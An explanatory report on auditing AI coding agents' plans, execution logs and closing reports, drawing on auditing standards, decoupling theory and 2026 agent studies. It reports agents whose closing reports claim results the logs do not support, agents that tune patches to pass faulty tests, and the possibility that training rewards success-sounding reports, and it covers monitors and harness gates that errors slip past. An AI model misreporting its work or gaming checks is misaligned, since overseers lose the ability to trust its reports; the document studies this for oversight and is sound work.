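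When human teams leave their records until late, the visible gaps often make reviewers cautious. An agent can easily fill every gap at the end of a session, which removes that warning sign even though nobody recorded anything more during the work.

The manufacturer need not forbid rewriting. A good design note, written once the agent knows how the code turned out, will help a maintainer more than five lines of early intentions, especially if it covers the approaches the agent tried and dropped. The log may show that the agent first put the dose check on the screen and then removed it, but it won't contain a reason unless the agent gave one at the time. The agent can supply a reason afterwards, and a maintainer can test it against the code, but the note can't establish whether that was the agent's reason at the time. The manufacturer should therefore file the note as a design description,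 marked with the date the agent wrote it, and keep the original plan unaltered next to the execution log.

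## Why does paperwork come apart from practice, and what do auditors trust instead?

In the 1970s, sociologists described a pattern similar to engineers filling in trace links the week before an inspection. In schools, hospitals and government offices, the documents met the rules while the daily work went on differently. They called this *decoupling*. Financial auditors have to allow for it in every company they examine, and they have written detailed rules about which evidence to rely on when the paperwork might be wrong. Those rules apply to an agent's plan better than the theory of decoupling does.

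### Why organisations decouple

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why modern organisations have so many departments, programmes and written procedures. Earlier researchers had found that staff often broke the rules, decisions went unimplemented, and inspection was too vague to control much. These findings cast doubt on the usual answer, which was that organisations with these structures do better because the structures coordinate the work.

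Meyer and Rowan proposed legitimacy as a second reason. Laws, professions and public opinion treat certain structures as the proper way to run a hospital or a factory. An organisation that adopts them can more easily get money and defend itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not the structures improve the work. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking their effects, though a myth in this sense can be true.

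Conforming causes trouble because general rules may not fit particular work. A curriculum set by the government, for example, may not suit the pupils in the room. Rules from different sources can also contradict each other. An organisation could refuse to conform, conform rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, admit that its structure doesn't fit its work, or promise to reform, but each of these would lose it support or make the work harder. Decoupling avoids these problems by letting the organisation keep its formal structure while staff do what circumstances require. The organisation then doesn't look too closely at the difference. Meyer and Rowan write that close inspection "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency".

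Paperwork can diverge from practice without fraud, because people assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith, overlook anomalies, and sort out problems informally so that the work gets done. A hospital whose paperwork doesn't match its practice may still treat its patients very well. So an inspector who finds that a record is wrong can't use it as evidence that the work was good, but hasn't shown that the work was bad.

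The theory also suggests that records of process should be less trustworthy than records of what the product does, because process is harder to inspect. Customers can inspect a car, so a car maker has limited room to decouple its paperwork from its practice, while it is much harder to inspect what a school has produced. Regulated software falls between the two. Anyone can enter a large dose on the infusion pump and see whether the pump blocks it, but nobody can tell from the pump whether two engineers reviewed the design in March.

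Meyer and Rowan illustrate their argument with examples but collected no new data. Their argument also leaves open why auditing keeps expanding although academics and practitioners criticise it, a question that Michael Power, an accounting scholar, has worked on for decades. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that auditors often check an organisation's own system of controls instead of the work itself. For example, they might confirm that the pump's manufacturer has a review procedure and that the forms are signed, without learning whether any review found a fault. In a later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), Power accepts that theories like Meyer and Rowan's explain why organisations adopt practices of doubtful value, but finds them weaker on how adoption happens and why the practices persist. His answer is the audit trail. Producing one creates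 accounts that an auditor can check and shapes the dispositions of the people who produce it. An engineer who has to attach a test record to every requirement could come to regard a requirement as finished once something is attached.

### What certified firms do

Much of the evidence on decoupling comes from research on ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management. A firm writes procedures that meet the standard, and an outside body audits the firm and issues a certificate. The research is relevant to medical devices because ISO 13485, the standard the FDA now applies to device makers, is modelled on the 2008 edition of ISO 9001.

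Georgiev and Georgiev (2023), in *Decoupling of a management standard*, compared 21 Bulgarian organisations certified to that edition to identify the informal practices managers used to get the certificate without adopting the whole standard. They found targeted noncompliance in two areas, top management commitment and documented information. Managers chose not to follow some requirements in these areas, although their organisations had formally adopted them and certifiers had accepted the organisations as compliant. Because all 21 were certified, a customer could not tell from the certificate which requirements a firm was ignoring.

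Olivier Boiral's *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012) drew on 60 interviews about how organisations prepare for and pass certification audits. He compared the organisations to students who want the degree more than the education and cram before the exam. Certification audits are normally scheduled in advance, so a firm has time to put its records in order first, as software teams do with their trace links. People who admit to this in an interview have little reason to invent it, so their accounts are more believable than a claim that everything was in order.

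Neither study gives a rate for firms in general. Georgiev and Georgiev themselves warn that noncompliance may have national characteristics.

Certification does change practice in some firms. In *Making Sense of Certification Internalization*, Danylak, Lins and colleagues (2022) studied certificates for information security and data protection. They reviewed 60 articles and interviewed 16 people from five IT providers and eight certification bodies or related organisations. Many interviewees said that comparing the criteria with what staff actually did was one of the most valuable parts of the process. Firms often had to write down their practices for the first time, and discovered things they had neglected. One provider adopted a more automated check of whether its employees' access rights were plausible. The comparison doesn't always lead to much change. Where a certificate required a record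 of how a provider processed data, the provider's team decided that knowing where to find the information was enough, and didn't build a new tool.

The earlier research that Danylak and colleagues reviewed found that firms adopted certification more deeply when they wanted to improve their own work and involved staff widely, and only superficially when they were responding to outside pressure and involved few employees. In their own interviews, Danylak and colleagues found that upkeep after the audit also plays a critical part. These are associations, and a well-run firm may find it easier both to involve its staff and to follow a standard. They also recruited some participants through their own research project on certification, though they interviewed auditors partly to offset a bias towards successful firms.

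An inspector can still look for upkeep in the dates of a firm's records. A firm that checks access rights every month will have results from months when no audit was near, while a firm that prepares only for the audit will have a cluster of records just before it.

### Doctors' charts compared with what doctors did

Researchers in emergency medicine have measured the gap between records and work by watching physicians, which is more direct than interviewing them. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) shadowed nine fully licensed trainee emergency physicians at two US teaching hospitals for *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*. They observed 20 patient encounters for each physician, 180 in all.

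The researchers compared two parts of the chart with what happened. The *review of systems* records the symptoms a physician asked about, grouped by body system, and the researchers checked it against audio recordings. The *physical examination* records what the physician looked at, felt or listened to, and they checked it against a checklist on which trained observers in the room noted each step. The people who extracted data from the charts and the people who worked on the observations couldn't see each other's material.

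The recordings confirmed 755 (38.5%) of the 1,961 body systems that physicians had documented as reviewed. In a typical chart, the physician claimed 14 systems and the recording confirmed five. Some charts included a blanket statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have reviewed all 14. Without those statements, the confirmed share rises to 54.2%. The observers confirmed 760 (53.2%) of the 1,429 physical examination entries that described something they could have seen.

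An unconfirmed entry may still be true. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates, who may have missed a step that a physician would notice, and a physician could have gone back to a patient without the observer. Pairs of observers agreed on 96.8% of the examination data, but two students can miss the same thing. Other features of the study favoured the physicians. When a symptom could belong to several systems, the researchers counted it in the way that maximised what the physician had done and minimised what the chart recorded. The physicians also knew they were being watched, although they thought the study was about how they used their time.

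Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, 3 of 55 documented examinations of that part of the body lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The physicians seem to have examined what was relevant to the complaint and documented much more than they examined. This fits Meyer and Rowan's theory quite well. Since 1995, the US agency that runs Medicare has tied payment to documentation, so documenting an extra examination could increase payment even if performing it would have been useless.

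But Berdahl and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the payment rules from that of electronic records, which fill in text automatically through templates and checkboxes. A physician who accepts a template for a normal examination may document ten things without deciding to claim any of them. Nine physicians from one training programme are also too few to represent the profession. Three others withdrew their data when they learned the study's real purpose, citing privacy.

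### A safety case that missed the fire

Most of the physicians' errors could do little harm, but the loss of an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft shows that this isn't always the case. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. It had a *safety case*, a documented argument that it was acceptably safe to fly. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn this up over the preceding years.

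Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" when it handed over its part of the work. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully or following its own safety management plan. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

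He knew where the fire had started, and hindsight makes a missed hazard look easier to find than it was. The unfinished hazards are stronger evidence, because a reader could have noticed them before the accident. The existence of the document seems to have reassured people who should have been checking its contents.

### How auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors can't assume that a company's records match its business, and they can't watch everything the company does. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, sets out their rules on evidence in *AS 1105*. Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing, where ISA 500 covers evidence and ISA 230 covers the auditor's own records.

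Evidence has to be relevant to the claim being tested. AS 1105 separates *occurrence*, whether recorded transactions took place, from *completeness*, whether the accounts include every transaction they should. An inspector tests the two in opposite directions. To test occurrence for the infusion pump, the inspector starts with a recorded test and looks for signs that somebody ran it. To test completeness, the inspector starts with the code changes and checks them against the records, as with the unexplained settings change in the trace matrix.

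Evidence also has to be reliable. The standard gives general rules for this:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence only from inside it.
- Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies or conversions, whose reliability depends on the controls over how the company made and kept them.
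- The company's own information is more reliable when its controls over that information work.

Suppose the pump's manufacturer says that two engineers review every design change. The auditor can begin by asking the engineers, which is called *inquiry*. Under AS 1105, inquiry of company staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. An engineer might misremember, or might want the company to look good, and the claim and its support would then share the same error because they come from the same source. Asking more engineers may not help much, since under the standard more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

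*Inspection* means examining records or physical things. The auditor could read the review forms and check the signatures, which shows that somebody signed. *Observation* means watching the next review take place, which gives direct evidence that the engineers know how to hold one. AS 1105 notes that this evidence covers only the moment of watching and that people may behave differently when watched, which is why Berdahl and colleagues hid the purpose of their study. *Reperformance* means repeating the procedure independently. An auditor with the right expertise could review an old change and see whether the same problems turn up. If the auditor finds an obvious fault that the signed form doesn't mention, the original review was poor or never happened.

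Auditors combine procedures because each makes up for a weakness in another. When evidence from two sources conflicts, AS 1105 requires the auditor to resolve the matter and consider what else in the audit it affects. An auditor who found a signed form for a review that never took place would have to ask about the other forms too.

### Why the date matters

ISA 500 treats a written record made during a meeting as more reliable than a later spoken account of what people said. Someone writing during the meeting has less time to forget and doesn't yet know which parts of the discussion will turn out to be awkward.

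Auditors apply the same principle to themselves. According to ISA 230, documentation prepared after the work is likely to be less accurate than documentation prepared at the time. The American standard, AS 1215, requires the file to show who completed the work and who reviewed it, with dates for both. After a fixed date, auditors may add to the file but may not remove anything, and they must record the date, author and reason for each addition. In May 2024 the PCAOB adopted amendments that cut the time for assembling the final file from 45 days after the audit report to 14, and SEC (2024) published them for comment.

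The physicians completed their charts soon after the encounters, yet many entries lacked support. An early date rules out some kinds of error, such as a faded memory or an account adjusted to fit later events, but a prompt record can still contain template text that doesn't match what happened.

### Where an agent's plan and closing report rank

Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, applies the auditors' approach to software written largely by AI agents. He takes two rules from the auditing standards: inquiry is weak evidence that needs support from inspection or reperformance, and undocumented work counts as not done. In his own study he questioned no one, graded only what published records could show, and counted the rest as undetermined.

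On the auditors' scale, the evidence of what the agent did in the dose-limit session would rank roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest. The last row is about the product instead.

| Evidence | Nearest equivalent in an audit | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A company's written procedure | What the agent proposed to do |
| Closing report | A written answer to an auditor's question | What the agent reported, which somebody can then check |
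| Execution log | A company record from an automated system | Which commands ran and what they returned |
| The inspector's own run of the full test suite | Reperformance | Whether the finished code passes now |

The plan was written before the work, which counts in its favor, but it is the wrong kind of evidence for what the agent actually did. It is the best available evidence of what the agent proposed, better than a later summary of the plan.

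The closing report, unlike the plan, describes what has happened. If the agent writes that all tests pass, an inspector can check the log, but until then the claim is an unverified statement by the audited party. The agent writes the report soon after the work, with the relevant results in its prompt unless the harness has replaced them with a summary, but this doesn't make the report independent evidence. Agreement between the plan and the closing report is also weaker support for either than it looks, because the same agent wrote both and had usually read the plan when it wrote the report.

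Whether the log counts as independent evidence depends on who is reviewing it. An engineer reviewing the agent's work can treat it as independent because the harness wrote it. For an FDA inspector, the log is company information, since the harness and the agent both belong to the manufacturer, and the inspector needs to know who could have edited it. Under AS 1105, auditors test company information for accuracy and completeness or test the controls over it.

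### Where the comparison with firms fails

Meyer and Rowan explain decoupling by what an organisation gains from it. A firm gets a certificate, or a hospital gets paid, without following the document fully, which would cost too much. An agent's plan can diverge from the work without any such gain. The agent may find the fault in a different file, or the plan may drop out of its prompt during a long session. Azarang describes a comparable failure in an automated pipeline that approved an AI system for release. The field that should have identified the system was empty in all 14 evidence records, and the pipeline's own checks didn't detect this. The cause was a wiring error from which no one stood to gain, and the people responsible repaired it within a week.

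Someone auditing the emergency physicians could predict that the unsupported entries would be in the parts of the examination that helped with billing but were irrelevant to the complaint. Someone inspecting an agent's work lacks that guide. If an agent skips a step because the plan is no longer in its prompt, the missing step may be the one that matters most.

The manufacturer still decides which sessions to file, and it has the same reasons as any other firm to prefer the tidy ones. Training might also give the agent something like an incentive, if people or automated graders reward reports that sound successful. An inspector can't tell from a single mismatch whether such training or an ordinary mistake caused it.

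Interviews are also less useful with agents than with people. Boiral learned how firms prepare for audits because people told him things that weren't in the files. An engineer can remember a conversation in a corridor, and an auditor can question two engineers separately and compare their answers. Questioning an agent in a reopened session may help the auditor find the right part of the log, but the agent answers from the saved text, so its answers aren't independent evidence.

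In other respects the agent is easier to audit than a firm. Berdahl and colleagues needed 12 observers and about a year to cover 240 encounters, including those they later dropped. A harness can log every tool call in every session with little effort. AS 1105 lets auditors examine every item instead of a sample when they can automate the procedure and apply it to all of them. Few human workplaces keep records complete enough for that, but a manufacturer could compare every closing report that mentions a test run with the log of its session.

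An inspector can also repeat an agent's work, which isn't possible with a consultation. The tests will normally give the same result on the same code. But the agent may take a different route the second time, so a new session is evidence of what it tends to do, not of what it did before. Even that requires the same model, instructions and tools. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software or running models and agents. He found none that recorded by default a fingerprint, computed from the contents, of the whole combination of model version, instructions, tools and settings. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for models and agents did record a version number by default, but a version number can come to refer to something different from what the inspector expects.

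Azarang also checked whether public software projects had the evidence that their own release procedures promised. He chose 15 projects because they had adopted tools that attach signed statements about how each release was built. He couldn't check seven of them because they published only source code where the signed software should have been. Of another seven that he could check, five had all the promised evidence.

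## Do agents do what their plans say?

Researchers can check an agent's plan by comparing it with a record of what happened. In some experiments from 2026, they gave the agent a plan and measured how closely it complied, which shows how well agents follow instructions. In others, the agent wrote the plan and then tried to carry it out. Such a plan is a forecast of the agent's own work, so it is closer to what an inspector would find in a session file. The evidence on given plans is richer, though, because researchers could change the plan and see what difference it made.

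### Scoring compliance with a given plan

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to repair bugs using SWE-agent, an open-source harness. The bugs came from SWE-bench Verified and from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to overlap less with models' training data. The four phases of the standard plan are navigation (N), reproduction with a new test (R), patching (P) and validation with new tests (V). A program labelled each action in the log with its phase, and the researchers computed three scores from the labels:

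- *Phase compliance* (PPC) = planned phases that occurred at least once ÷ all planned phases.
- *Order compliance* (POC) = LIS ÷ all planned phases. To find LIS, list the step at which each phase first occurred, in the planned order, and take the length of the longest increasing subsequence.
- *Phase fidelity* (PPF) = planned phases ÷ (planned phases + other kinds of phase that occurred).

Overall plan compliance (PC) is the geometric mean of the three measures, PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3), so a high score on one cannot fully make up for a low score on another.

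Three runs from the paper illustrate the scoring. In the first, the agent went through navigation (N), reproduction (R), patching (P) and validation (V), then patched and validated again. It scores 1 because only the first occurrence of each phase counts. In the second, the agent spent steps 1 to 4 on reproduction before navigating the code. N, R, P and V first occurred at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10, and the longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, so POC is 3/4. In the third, the agent navigated, patched and submitted, so PPC is 2/4. POC is also 2/4 because a missing phase can't be in the right place. Skipping a phase therefore lowers both scores. Running the project's existing tests, which the standard plan doesn't mention, would lower PPF to 4/5.

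By these formulas, the dose-limit session scores about 0.74. An agent that did everything in order except run the full test suite would score 0.86, and so would one that did everything except update the link to the requirement. An inspector would care far more about the missing test run. The scores are useful for comparing models, but an inspector can't use them to judge whether a single session is acceptable.

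The labels seem reliable. Two people labelled 320 actions without seeing the program's labels, and all three sets agreed almost perfectly (0.99, where 1 is full agreement). But a label only identifies the kind of action, so if an agent writes a useless test after the patch and runs it, that still counts as validation.

### What agents did with the plans they got

The four models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and Mistral's Devstral-small. Given the standard plan, Devstral-small consistently went through the phases in order and ran the existing tests as well. GPT-5 mini also ran those tests but usually skipped the reproduction phase. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, but it often left out phases or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least.

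For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, runs that fixed the bug had significantly higher compliance than runs that didn't. The other two models showed no clear difference.

Liu and colleagues then changed the plan in seven ways.

| Change | What the agents did | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini kept much of the standard workflow; the DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched | Fewer for all four, especially DeepSeek-R1 |
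| Reproduction removed | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still did it in some runs | Fewer for all four |
| Validation removed | Some agents validated anyway | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | DeepSeek-V3 got caught up in test setup | Slightly fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary added at the end | Little change, except in DeepSeek-R1 | Little change, except in DeepSeek-R1 |
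| Patch moved before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 often complied; Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first | No real change for DeepSeek-V3, moderately fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| Reminder of the plan every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more; the others stayed about the same | More for all four |

The evidence that an incomplete plan is worse than none is weaker for DeepSeek-R1 than for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. When the plan changed, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote its tool calls as plain text, which the harness couldn't run. This happened on 349 bugs when the plan left out reproduction, and it looks more like a technical failure than a response to bad advice. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently with that plan than with no plan, so the plan apparently led them to drop a step that helped them.

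Devstral-small, by contrast, seems to have kept its usual order regardless of the plan. When given the reordered plan, it had an order score of 0.75 on the bugs it fixed, which is the score for having one phase out of place.

The reminders support the idea that a plan loses influence as the prompt fills up with other text. Agents also complied less on SWE-bench Pro, by 13% on average. Many runs there alternated between navigating and patching without reaching validation. But that comparison covers only 31 bugs, because the researchers excluded bugs that no model could fix.

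When Liu and colleagues ran agents with the standard plan three times under identical conditions, the results differed significantly between runs. They therefore repeated the analysis on only the bugs that each model either always fixed or never fixed, and compliance was nearly the same as before.

### Why a match is weak evidence

Devstral-small mostly followed the standard plan even when nobody gave it one. It probably learned the plan in training, since programmers have long repaired bugs by the same four steps and harness developers put those steps into their prompts. Liu and colleagues also suspect that some models were trained on successful repairs of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

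An inspector who finds that a log matches a plan should therefore ask how often the log would look the same without the plan. An unusual step is much better evidence than a routine one, as two invented examples show. If agents read the code, edit it and run a test in 90% of sessions with a plan and 75% of sessions without one, a match is only 1.2 times as likely with the plan, so it is very weak evidence that the agent used it. If agents update the link to the dose requirement in 90% of sessions where the plan tells them to and 5% of sessions where it doesn't, an updated link is 18 times as likely with the instruction.

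A plan may still affect an agent that doesn't fully follow it. The DeepSeek models complied poorly with the standard plan, yet they fixed substantially fewer bugs without it. Liu and colleagues infer that the plan kept the agents focused even when they skipped parts of it. Finding such an effect requires an experiment that removes or replaces the plan, not just a comparison of one plan with one log.

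### Standing instructions in real projects

Developers also leave instructions for agents in files such as AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session. These files show how agents treat written guidance outside a benchmark, though they aren't plans for a particular task. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared such files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made in 268 public projects. A language model wrote a small script to check each instruction. For a rule about method naming style, for example, the script would look at the method names in the changed files.

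The researchers could check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit, and the mean compliance rate was 59.8%. Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Part of this split arises because 540 instructions had only one relevant commit, so they could only score 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents followed 86.2% either every time or never. A reviewer who checks a few instructions and finds them all followed has therefore learned little about the rest.

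The mean compliance rate was 49.2% for instructions about testing and 63.6% for instructions about the details of how to write the code. Commits by GitHub's Copilot complied more often (66.0%) than those by Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%), but the projects using each agent also gave different kinds of instructions.

All these rates are rough. One of the researchers read 94 of the scripts and found that only 67 correctly checked their instruction. A common mistake was to treat an example in the file as a literal requirement, which understates compliance. Many scripts also reported compliance when they found nothing to check, which overstates it if an irrelevant commit was not filtered out. There was also no comparison group, so some agents counted as following a rule may have written the code that way without it.

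The study also had to leave out instructions that don't visibly change the files. Voria and colleagues' example is running a linter, a tool that flags errors and poor style in code. "Run the full test suite", the most important step in the dose-limit session, is the same kind of instruction, so nobody could tell from the finished code whether the agent had done it.

### Plans that agents write themselves

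Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied agent-written plans. The model chose a type of plan and wrote one for the task. The harness then put that plan into the prompt of an ordinary agent, which chose its actions one at a time.

A program compared each plan with the log. It discarded any text that didn't describe an action and tried to match each remaining step to an action in the log. A run passed only if the program could match every step in the planned order, although the agent could do other things in between. In one example, the plan is to go to a countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent visits a second countertop before it finds the mug, but this extra stop doesn't count against it. If it had gone to the coffee machine without cleaning the mug, the whole run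 would have failed.

These are the percentages of runs that passed:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45%. It refers to only three benchmarks, which implies that WebArena is excluded, but the range also omits Gemma's 12.1% on software repairs. The full range is 12.1% to 67.9%. Oota and colleagues attribute the higher WebArena figures to short plans, which they say average 3.3 to 3.8 steps. But their detailed results list averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps, no shorter than the plans for software repairs, so the reason for WebArena's higher figures is unclear.

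The software row matters most for coding agents. In that row, about three quarters or more of each model's runs failed the test, and the pump session would fail it too.

Longer plans passed less often. On software repairs, 13–26% of plans with four or five steps passed, depending on the model, compared with 4–16% of those with six or seven. Some of this drop would occur even if agents followed each step equally well, because a longer plan has more steps that can go wrong. For example, an agent with an independent 80% chance of completing each step in order would pass on 33% of five-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. Longer plans may also go with harder tasks.

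Some agents may also have failed to follow their plans only because they ran out of actions before the last steps. Oota and colleagues allowed at most 24 actions per task. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that three other models averaged between 21 and 70 steps on the same software benchmark, with a limit on cost instead of actions.

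People also found it hard to decide whether a run had followed its plan. Two annotators judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71, a chance-corrected score of only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. Judging whether a run followed its plan is much harder than deciding whether an action is a patch or a test. So the percentages are approximate, and two inspectors with the same plan and log might well disagree.

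### Making the harness enforce the plan

Oota and colleagues also built software that controls how the agent works through its plan. With a fixed plan, the software takes the agent through the steps without letting it replan. With a sequential plan, the agent can revise the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical plan splits the task into subgoals, which the software assigns to separate workers. With a search, the agent writes up to four alternative plans, the software tries each from a fresh start, and a model picks the best attempt.

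Success rates often rose. With the type of plan that worked best on each benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 48.0% to 91.8% on the household tasks and from 36.0% to 44.2% on software repairs. When the model chose the type itself, it reached 72.1% and 41.5%, and on WebArena it did slightly worse than with an unenforced plan (46.0% against 47.2%).

Search, which gets several attempts, was the best type on the household tasks. To test whether extra attempts explained the gain, the researchers let an ordinary agent with no plan try each task three times and had the same kind of judge choose one attempt. This agent reached only 52.6% on the household tasks, so extra attempts explain little of the gain there. On software repairs it reached 41.0%, not far below the best enforced plan.

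An agent can leave a plan unfinished even when software enforces the order of its steps. Hierarchical plans did best on software repairs, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed an average of 2 of about 14 planned steps and finished the whole plan in 0.5% of runs. Nearly all of its successful repairs must have come from unfinished plans. Anyone who assumed that every step was done because the software enforced the plan would have been wrong about almost every run.

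A lighter approach is to block only the worst departures. In their monitoring study, Liu and colleagues added a program called LivePlan to SWE-agent. It checks each action beforehand and stops the agent from patching code it hasn't located, finishing without a patch, or submitting a patch it hasn't validated. When it blocks an action, it also gives advice, sometimes from a stronger model. After blocking five actions in a row, it lets the agent go ahead.

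LivePlan raised the share of bugs fixed by 5 to 15 percentage points across three models and two benchmarks. The advice seems to have mattered more than the blocking. On SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V3 fixed 21.8% of bugs without LivePlan, 34.1% with the full system, and 25.0% when stock messages replaced the stronger model's advice.

Some harnesses apply stricter rules. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026), the agent can't use any tool until it submits a plan that fits a fixed diagram of permitted steps. The harness logs the plan as pairs of step and tool, which are easier to compare with the execution log than free text is. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable skills for agents, describes test-driven workflows in which the agent can't write the code before the test. It concludes that such rules trade flexibility for reliability and a clear audit trail.

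Even a strict gate can miss errors. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a gate that blocked 63 tool calls, nearly all because the agent had already done the step, but still let through 36 errors. When a user asked for a step too early, the agent did the missing earlier steps and then the requested one. Each call was permissible when the agent made it, although nobody had requested the extra steps. Similarly, a gate on the pump project could make the agent write a test before adding the dose limit, but it couldn't ensure that the test tries a dose above the maximum.

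### Would today's best models do better?

The four models in the experiment in which agents were given plans date from 2025 or just before. Oota and colleagues used small or inexpensive models from 2026. None of these is close to the strongest models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so the percentages above probably don't apply to those stronger models.

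In the LivePlan study, a monitor detected DeepSeek-V3 breaking the standard plan on 80.7% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 43.9%, and MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest of the three at fixing bugs, on only 1.9%. But MiniMax-M2.5 is a specialist coding model, and the standard plan may describe what it does anyway, so its low rate doesn't show that it would follow an unusual plan or one it had written itself.

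In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 11.5% of users' reports of agents going wrong described an agent leaving the expected course, for example by abandoning a plan it had agreed with the user. Only 0.5% described an agent that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how many sessions had either problem, and users may notice a broken agreement more readily than a plan the agent should have dropped.

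### When an agent should depart from its plan

GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction step on easier bugs, where the description probably contained enough to find the fault, and followed the standard plan more closely on harder ones. Since it was less likely to fix the harder bugs, this could explain why its failed runs were, if anything, slightly more compliant than its successful ones.

Reproducing the bug sometimes did harm. With a plan, each of the four models failed to fix between 11 and 34 bugs that it fixed without one. Only 4 to 16 of these differences per model held up across repeated runs, so most were probably due to chance. In the logs, Liu and colleagues found that agents following the plan had written faulty reproduction tests and then kept changing the patch to pass them. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers warn that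 a model might have managed this only because it had seen the solution in training.

An agent can do worse by faithfully following a wrong plan. The LivePlan study also tested a method in which a stronger model reads a finished attempt and writes a new plan for the next one. In one case, the plan included writing code in a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and gave up without a patch, although it had fixed the same bug earlier without that plan. With this method, DeepSeek-V3's success rate on SWE-bench Pro fell from 21.8% to 18.8%.

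Other departures from the plan add useful work. Some successful LivePlan runs scored lower on phase fidelity because the agent ran extra tests to check that the patch hadn't broken anything. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat compliance as one signal about a run and shouldn't try to maximise it.

An agent doesn't have to replan at every surprise. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) analyses the choice mathematically. Repairing a plan keeps the parts that still work, while replanning starts again and takes more work on larger problems. Under certain conditions, the best policy is to continue with a somewhat outdated plan, even one the agent would never choose afresh, until the mismatch passes a threshold. The paper also works out how valuable stability must be for a worse, repaired plan to be preferable to a new one. Stability is probably quite valuable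 in regulated work, where someone may have to approve the new plan. *StateM* (2026) describes a harness that allows for both stability and revision. It enforces a written workflow that the agent and the user can both see and edit, and it keeps the workflow's history available to them.

Difficulty alone doesn't justify departing from a plan. On SWE-bench Pro, the DeepSeek models often omitted the planned validation, apparently because they were still struggling with the patch rather than because they had found a better approach.

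In the infusion pump example, suppose the log shows that the agent tried to run the full test suite, but the suite failed to start because half the tests need a physical pump. Running only the new test would then be reasonable, but someone would still have to run the other tests on a real pump.

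## Do agents' closing reports say what happened?

Developers often read an agent's closing report and little else. If the agent couldn't run half the tests, a reviewer who doesn't open the log will find out only if the agent mentions it in the report. Researchers have compared thousands of these reports with logs. The reports leave out nearly everything the agent did, which is mostly harmless. More seriously, many also include results that the logs don't support.

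### Measuring what a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took their 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers recorded while working on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and 82.9% of the sessions used Claude Code. To compare prose with tool calls, they converted each plan, log and report into a sequence of actions, each assigned one of six types: read, write (create or edit a file), execute (run a command, test or build), network (fetch something online), orchestrate (update a task list or direct another agent) and other. A program sorted the tool calls by tool name and command. A language model split the prose into steps and claims, which the program sorted by the words in them.

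They then compared the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R). In the formulas below, |P| is the number of steps in the plan, |R| is the number of claims in the report, and LCS is the length of the longest series of action types that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

- *Divergence* = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|. It is 0 when every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, and 1 when none does.
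- *Omission* = 1 − (log entries that at least one claim refers to ÷ all log entries).
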